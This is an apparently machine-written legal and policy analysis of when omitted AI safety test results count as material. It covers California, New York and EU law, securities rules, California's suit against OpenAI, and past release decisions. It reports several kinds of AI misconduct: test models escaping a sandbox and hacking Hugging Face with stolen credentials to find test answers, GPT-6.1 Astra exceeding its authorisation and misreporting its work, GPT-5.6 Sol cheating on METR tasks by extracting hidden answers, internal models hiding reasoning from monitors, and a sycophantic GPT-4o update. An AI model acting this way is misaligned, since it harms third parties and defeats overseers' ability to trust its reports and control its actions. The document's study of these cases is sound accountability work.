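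SB 53 indirectly covers omissions within a company. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments as part of the release decision, and the state can fine the developer for breaking that framework. If OpenAI's staff left out a score that its framework requires them to pass to the Safety Advisory Group, the company might have broken California law even if the score would not have changed the group's recommendation. However, a company can reduce this risk by promising less in its framework.

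The act also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. An evaluator who thinks managers have hidden a result could use either route, although a quarterly report may reach the board after the model is released.

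Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This requirement is broader than the one for transparency reports, which covers only assessments under the framework. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a public-records request.

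### Misleading statements and redactions in California

SB 53 also forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not mention omissions, but the word "misleading" naturally covers half-truths. The invented system card with its 10% estimate would plausibly violate the ban, but a card that said nothing about the danger probably would not.

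The act doesn't define "materially". A court would probably ask whether the statement would mislead a reasonable reader about something important, as courts do in securities cases under *TSC*. Nothing in the wording suggests that the state must prove the developer would have made a different release decision.

An exception covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a team that left out a positive result because it sincerely distrusted the test would meet only the first. A flaw the team recorded before seeing the score would help show that its distrust was reasonable, but doubts that first appeared a week before launch would not. The exception applies only to statements, so it does not excuse a developer for leaving a required item out of its transparency report.

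Developers may redact published documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, and investigators can later see what it was, but these rules don't cover a result that the developer never put in the document.

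A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.01% of that revenue, so the bad publicity might well matter more. The ban on misleading statements also binds smaller developers, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The fine depends on the violation's severity, so a court could base it on the omission's likely effect on the decision, as American nuclear regulators did.

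### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about their safety documents. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Because the 2025 wording included "omissions", New York could have argued that a developer violated the law by knowingly leaving out a result, if the gap was materially misleading. If the amended ban mentions only statements, as California's does, the state must identify a sentence that the missing result made misleading, or show that the law required the document to include the result. This difference could decide a case about a one-paragraph system card, but it matters less for a detailed card, which will usually contain a relevant sentence.

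Losing the word would not necessarily make the law weaker overall. New York's 2025 version applied only to developers that acted knowingly, which is hard to prove when the evaluation team and the people who write the system card work in different departments. California's ban does not require knowledge, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A state could therefore punish a careless half-truth more easily under California's wording, though deliberate silence could be easier to punish under the 2025 version.

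Both kinds of ban depend on someone discovering the missing result. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which can help uncover such results if the auditors see the developer's internal test records, as embedded assessors do.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires more detail, but much of it goes to officials instead of the public. Developers of general-purpose models must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

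A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a model report, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report describes the model, the risks the company identified, the results of its analysis and the safeguards it chose. It must also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The last item, like the similar one in STREAM, makes the company commit in advance to what kind of evidence would undermine its decision.

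The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model has been materially undermined, for example by further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The first rule implies a materiality test between the decisive-difference test and the reasonable-decision-maker test. In the example release, a decision-maker with a holding point of 40% would keep the model available after learning that the chance of danger was 34% rather than 10%. But if the justification for release relied on the 10% figure, it would be materially undermined, and the company would have to update the report.

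A company that signs the code can still write a justification so general that no single result undermines it, and one that refuses to sign has to follow only the act. But the act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

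Because the duty covers "incomplete" answers, an omission can breach it without creating a half-truth. If the Commission asks for all results on cyberattacks and the company sends thirty-nine out of forty, the answer is incomplete even if the fortieth would not have changed anyone's mind. The scope of the duty depends on the wording of the request, and an official who doesn't know about a test may not ask for it. A request for "all results" avoids this problem but gives officials much more to read.

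### Investors and Anthropic's listing

American securities law separates silence from half-truths more sharply than the AI statutes do. Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against securities fraud, forbids making untrue statements of material fact or leaving out material facts when the omission makes a company's statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that pure omissions do not violate this rule.

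Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public reports. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that a regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the trend. The Supreme Court held that breaking that regulation was not enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission made something Macquarie had said misleading.

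Likewise, an investor in an AI company could not use this rule to sue over a hidden score on tests for biological risk if the company had never mentioned those tests. If the company had said that its models performed safely on them, the investor might have a claim, but would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Silence can still be unlawful after the ruling, because the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules.

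Liability is broader for a registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC when it first offers its shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contained a material falsehood or half-truth, or left out a material fact that was "required to be stated therein". In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court contrasted this wording with Rule 10b-5(b), which contains no similar ban on omitting required facts. Buyers suing under section 11 do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, although the company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall in the share price.

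Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which makes its registration statement important for AI safety disclosure. Companies must describe the main risks of investing in them, and for an AI developer these include the possibility that its models will cause serious harm. A general warning doesn't necessarily protect a company that already knows of a specific problem. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose filings had warned of privacy risks without disclosing that Google had already found a flaw exposing users' data. By the same reasoning, a warning that models "could" develop dangerous abilities might be a half-truth if tests had already found them.

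Courts judge a registration statement as of the date it took effect, so a test result that arrived a week later would not make the statement defective. The company might still have to disclose that result in a later report.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Consumer-protection law can apply to misleading statements about safety even if no investor lost money. In November 2026, California used it against OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools.

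KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

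Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had suitable safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop models from breaking out. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored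 or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

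A record of models escaping during tests is clearly relevant to a release decision, since it helps show how closely the developer must supervise them and whether its safeguards work. But the deception claim depends on the difference between what OpenAI told people about its testing and what the state says was happening, not on a general duty to publish that record. If OpenAI had never described its monitoring or its sandboxes, this part of the case would be much weaker.

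The state relies on two laws. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts generally treat a practice as fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on it. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. A nuisance claim does not require a misleading statement, so it does not matter whether an omission was material.

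It may still be hard to determine whose decision matters for the fraud claim. A person choosing a chatbot might not care how OpenAI isolates its experimental models, but a company that could be the next target would care a great deal. If the court considers only the reasonable customer, OpenAI could argue that its assurances were immaterial. The state would do better to argue that OpenAI addressed them to the general public, who also had to decide whether to object to the testing or protect themselves against it.

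California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from unlawful conduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The penalty per defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. These points may help OpenAI resist a court order about its future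 conduct, but they help less against the deception claim, which concerns what it said before the attack. No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November, the day after California filed the suit.

The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI had to disclose to investigators. The California Attorney General says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so it can create a duty to disclose where no reporting law applies. If the state's account is right, withholding this information from investigators is easier to condemn than not telling the public, because the investigators had asked for it directly.

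KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but most categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that occurs in evaluations designed to elicit it.

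It is debatable whether the exclusion covered OpenAI's test, though KQED thought it did. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. The state alleges that some of the company's models have tried to deceive monitors, and if any did so during this test, the exclusion might not apply. Even then, SB 53 would have required a report only to the state, not to the public. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 leaves room for such suits by stating that its duties add to those under other laws.

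Others besides California are using consumer-protection law in this way. Florida's attorney general announced a suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. A ruling in any of these cases could help show how specific a company's safety promise must be before an undisclosed problem makes it misleading.

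### The duties compared

The table sets out the main duties. Where a law does not define materiality, the last column gives the most likely reading.

| Duty | Audience | What triggers it | Test of materiality it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | A large developer releases a new or substantially modified model | List rule, based on the developer's own framework, with some judgement about what to summarise |
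| SB 53 duty to follow the framework | Often the company's own decision-makers | The framework promises a step, such as an internal report | List rule, if the framework names the results to report |
| SB 53 summaries on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | List rule covering any assessment, with some judgement about what to summarise |
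| SB 53 ban on misleading statements | Anyone the statement reaches | The developer makes a statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Reasonable-decision-maker test |
| EU code's model report | EU AI Office | Release of a model, or a serious weakening of the case for releasing it | List rule at release; for updates, whether the result undermines the developer's justification |
| EU information request | European Commission | A formal request | List rule set by the request |
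| Rule 10b-5(b) | Investors | A company's statement would mislead without the missing fact | Reasonable-decision-maker test, with an investor as the decision-maker |
| Registration statement | Buyers of the shares | A company registers shares for sale to the public | Reasonable-decision-maker test, with an investor as the decision-maker, for required facts and half-truths |
| Unfair Competition Law, fraud claim | Public in California | A business practice is likely to deceive people | Reasonable-decision-maker test, with a member of the public as the decision-maker |

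## How often test results have changed AI releases

Anyone who claims that a missing result would have changed a release decision needs evidence that such results do change decisions. Developers have explained only a few decisions in enough detail to provide it. Besides GPT-5.3-Codex, the clearest examples are four models that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or held back, and one update that OpenAI released despite its testers' doubts. In each case the people deciding already had the evidence, and how they used it is an imperfect guide to what they would have done with evidence they lacked.

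### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4 together. Sonnet 4 got the company's baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2, while Opus 4 got Level 3, which added software that checks conversations in real time and blocks help with weapons, along with stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 describes a trial that tested how much the models could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had one of the models without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divides each group's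 score by the control group's and calls the result "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All the participants made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below both thresholds, but the company thought it was too close to rule out the need for Level 3. This was sensible with such small groups. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9, which is above the lower threshold.

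Other evidence also supported Level 3. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model needed Level 3. Deloitte's experts also saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. But Opus 4 beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than an older Claude model. Anthropic omitted some results and thresholds from the card because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have chosen Level 3 without the uplift trial.

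Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it, so an inconclusive result could trigger them. When Anthropic launched its previous model, it also expected that it might soon need Level 3, and it wanted to refine the protections before they became necessary. It might therefore have used them even if Opus 4 had scored slightly lower. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI asked whether the evaluations supported the decision at all.

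Anthropic made its decision on Sonnet 4 with incomplete evidence. It had run the uplift trial on an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the released one. It planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision, so it was in effect applying the decisive-difference test before it had those results.

### Two models restricted for their hacking ability

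In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this as the main reason for limiting access. The same abilities could help defenders find flaws or attackers exploit them, so the company gave access only to a small number of partners, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

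According to a footnote in the card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's formal assessment had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, so someone predicting the decision from the policy alone would have wrongly expected a general release.

Anthropic released a version to the public nine weeks later, after changing the safeguards. It had said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the new model, Fable 5, passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos itself was still dangerous, and in a recent test it needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

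Just Security argued that restricting Mythos gave only temporary protection, because other developers would soon have similar models. It also reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. A test result can therefore change a release decision without preventing much of the harm.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a similar case, except that the developer's policy did require action. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that after a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It slowed the release to add safety testing. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding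 each step.

The release began two days later. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, for other users, the safeguards could block legitimate work misidentified as an attack.

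It is less clear how much of the delay came from the test results. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI said that securing its research systems afterwards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The evaluations explain the restrictions on Astra's cyber functions well, but they explain its release date less well because some of the security work would have happened anyway.

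### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but called off the launch in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It also fell short in how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and preventing laziness, the company's term for giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

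The problem was therefore the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mother Jones, citing Jain's comments to the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. A developer that has just advertised an improvement has a reason not to release a successor that is worse in a related way.

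The Kenyan broadcaster KBC called OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout "a rare instance" of a major developer pulling a release over safety concerns. But outsiders know little about how OpenAI made the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the halt but said there needed to be a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

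The timing also makes the case hard to generalise from. OpenAI announced the decision on the same day that it apologised for its models' intrusion into Australian government websites, and after months of criticism over Hugging Face. Executives in that position may have been unusually willing to hold a release, and the same test results might not have stopped one at another time.

### The update that OpenAI released despite doubts

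In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes with unusual frankness how the company weighed conflicting evidence before releasing the update.

The update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small share of users who trialled it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding on releases, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

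OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

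The people who made the decision knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to numbers that looked more solid. An estimate of what a company would have done with a missing warning should therefore consider the form the warning would have taken, because a vague remark from an experienced tester can be correct and still not change the decision.

A sycophancy score might have changed OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company withdrew it within three days once it had clear evidence, and nothing suggests that it would have ignored equally clear evidence a week earlier. The more important omission was probably the sycophancy test, which was not part of the company's release process.

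Even a bad score might not have blocked the launch under the rules at the time. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (when a model makes things up) more to track progress than to stop a release. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seventeen months later fits that promise, although OpenAI had other reasons for caution by then.

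### When a company changes its commitments

A company's commitments are some of the best evidence of what it would have done with a missing test result, but only while they are in force. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them, according to Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Opus 4 was the first real test of that pledge. In February 2026 the company revised its policy, dropping its commitment to unilaterally pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Mint.

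Under the new policy, Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed the policy's capability thresholds, and it must now give more attention to the overall level of risk. But test results determine less directly what the company must do. Under the old rules, investigators could check whether a missing score would have put the model over a threshold, then see what the company had promised to do in that case. Now they have to estimate how its leaders would have used their discretion.

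Suppose the developer in the example release had promised to hold back any model with more than a 20% chance of serious danger. The omitted result raises the estimated chance from 10% to about 34%, so a developer that kept its promise would have held the model back. If the developer had dropped the promise a month before the release, the result alone would not show whether it would have held the model back, because investigators would also have to work out how high the chance of danger had to be for the chief executive to do so.

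Even a promise still in force does not prove that an awkward test result would have changed the release, since the company could have rewritten the promise first. Investigators should therefore look at the policy in force on the day of the decision, rather than a stricter version the company had already abandoned or a better one it adopted after something went wrong. They should also consider how easily the company could have changed the policy.

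In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the change in a statement accusing Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments. The signatories included two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow. They are right that the company is now less tightly bound, but its decisions are not necessarily less cautious. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the new policy, although it was not obliged to.

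### Employees' fears about unreleased models

The published cases may soon be out of date. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her account drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

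Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

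The report is weak evidence about any particular release because its sources are mostly anonymous, it contains no test scores, and it describes fears about what executives will do rather than what they did. It does suggest that people inside one company can disagree widely about when to hold a release. Anthropic's reply also leaves the company free to decide either way, because "may" commits it to much less than the pledge it dropped in February.

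The report also points to a gap in the public record. If the two companies are holding back models because of alarming test results, those are also changed release decisions, but the companies have not explained most of them.

### What the record can support

The cases differ in whether the developer's own policy called for a change.

| Model | Evidence before the decision | Did the developer's policy require a change? | What happened to the release |
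|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Biological tests that could not rule out danger | Yes, because Anthropic had not established that the model was far enough below the threshold | Went ahead with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong hacking ability | No | Limited to partners; a restricted public version followed nine weeks later |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking ability at the Critical threshold | Yes | Slowed, then released in stages with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
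| GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepping its authority and misreporting its work | Unclear; OpenAI cited its general standard for safety and alignment | Planned October launch shelved |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts, against good scores and user feedback | No | Went ahead unchanged, then withdrawn within days |

Test results have mostly changed the terms or date of a release and have seldom stopped one. Precedents at both companies support a critic's claim that a developer would have added safeguards or waited if it had seen a particular result, and that claim is enough for the decisive-difference test. None of these cases supports the stronger claim that a developer would have abandoned its model for good. Even the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows only that OpenAI would miss a planned launch.

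The evidence changed the decision in four of these five cases, but 80% would be a poor estimate of the true rate, because a release that went ahead over testers' doubts and caused no obvious trouble would never appear in the record. Suppose developers had received 20 alarming results and changed the release after four of them. They explained those four, which made them look responsible, and had to explain a fifth because the release went wrong in public. Outsiders would see changes in four cases out of five, although the true rate was 20%.

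The published record could also understate how often alarming results change releases, because developers can cancel or delay models without saying so. If ten more alarming results had led to unannounced cancellations or delays, the true rate would be 14 out of 30, or 47%. Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic had never published a system card for a model that it did not make generally available, so a model it dropped earlier would have no published system card. Not every unannounced cancellation is about safety, however. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that OpenAI had scrapped a model called Arrakis because it was less efficient than expected.

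The useful figure is the share of alarming results that changed a decision, but nobody outside the companies knows how many alarming results there have been. Counting every release would not help, because most releases follow reassuring results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, for example, its *System Card* (2026) reported no new concerning alignment properties, so that release doesn't show how the company would have treated an alarming result.

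A company's stated reasons may also be incomplete. It can truthfully cite safety as a reason for a delay and leave out a commercial one, such as a shortage of computing power. The most useful comparison is therefore between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, because the same company tested both models under the same policy and treated them differently when their results differed. But several results supported the same decision, so no single result was clearly decisive.

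All five cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven developers, had reported a trial like the one it ran on Opus 4. These cases are weak evidence of how an alarming result would have affected release decisions at a developer that has never reported such a trial or explained a delay.

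## Estimating what a reasonable decision-maker would have done

Investigators have to estimate what a developer would have done with a result that its decision-makers never saw, because past releases are too few and too selectively reported to show it. The estimate depends on what the result shows about the model, how dangerous the model already seemed, how dangerous a model must seem before a reasonable person would hold it back, and what the decision-maker could have done besides releasing the model or holding it back.

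In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a man sentenced to death in Florida argued that his lawyer had served him badly. The U.S. Supreme Court said that judges deciding whether better work would have changed the sentence should assume a decision-maker who applies the rules reasonably and impartially, and ignore whether the actual judge was unusually harsh or lenient. Under the same rule, investigators of an AI release would ignore evidence that a particular chief executive always dismisses warnings. They could still look at what other developers did with similar results, since that helps show which responses are reasonable.

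### What the result shows

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

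Someone deciding on a release would draw very different conclusions from these figures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. At 270 hours it was far outside the range METR could measure, because only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. A developer that published only the 11.3-hour figure would have followed METR's standard method but still given readers far too much confidence in the number.

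How to score the cheating also depends on the decision. A stolen answer shows little ability to carry out long research projects, but the cheating is the main finding if the question is whether the model stays within its instructions. METR was even somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected incidents in its own use of the model and shared them, which suggested that it would also notice worse tendencies. Investigators therefore can't say what a missing time horizon would have changed until they have established which decision it was for.

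A result can also be ambiguous when nobody cheats. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

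A developer could truthfully summarise this as "no significant difference". But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. After seeing the data, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. An analysis chosen after the main result deserves less trust than one fixed in advance, though this one makes better use of the data.

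The trial's power determines how much its main result should reassure anyone. Suppose a model is dangerous if it doubles a beginner's odds, 100 in every 1,000 models are dangerous, and the trial gives a false alarm for 5% of safe models. It would then find no significant difference for 64 of the dangerous models and 855 of the safe ones. Someone who thought a model was 10% likely to be dangerous should therefore lower that estimate only to about 7% after such a finding. Because this is rather weak evidence of safety, a developer would mislead readers more by presenting the trial as proof of safety than by leaving it out of the system card.

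Ordinary test scores also often differ between evaluators. Ghosh and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in about half of cases. Investigators should ask what scores other evaluators got before deciding how much one missing score would have influenced a reasonable decision-maker.

### How dangerous the model already seemed

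METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also did not think the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In effect, METR started with an estimate from other evidence and changed it little in response to a measurement that could mean either 11 or 270 hours.

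Evaluators often take their starting estimate from an earlier model. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it began from its previous finding that incremental successors to GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks, and judged the new model to be a low-risk improvement of that kind. This is sensible because most models resemble their predecessors. But if the estimate for the earlier model was too low, the error carries over to the next one. The method is also least reliable for a model that differs markedly from its predecessors, which is when a missing result would matter most.

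In the example release, the omitted result is about 4.7 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. It would raise a starting estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 3% to 13%, from 10% to 34%, or from 20% to 54%. A developer accused of hiding the result therefore has a reason to claim afterwards that the model had seemed very safe, so investigators should reconstruct the starting estimate from what staff wrote before the release.

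### When reasonable people have different holding points

Reasonable decision-makers have different holding points, so investigators need to consider a range and estimate what share of decisions the omitted result would have changed. If holding points are spread evenly from 5% to 60%, and the chance of danger without the result is 10%, about one in eleven decision-makers would have held the model back anyway. The result raises the chance of danger to 34%, so those with holding points between 10% and 34% would have changed their minds. They make up 24 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or about 48% of those who would otherwise have released the model.

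A 48% chance that a reasonable decision-maker would have acted differently falls just short of "more likely than not," so an investigator applying that standard would rule the omission immaterial. The omission is material under the "reasonable probability" standard, which the Supreme Court applied in *Kyles* and *Strickland*, because a 48% chance of a different decision clearly undermines confidence in the release.

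The even spread is an assumption, and nobody has surveyed reasonable people to check it. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer. The last column covers only people who would have released the model without the result.

| Change to the example | Danger before the result | Danger after it | Share who would have held with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 34% | 48% |
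| Starting estimate of 3% | 3% | 13% | 14% |
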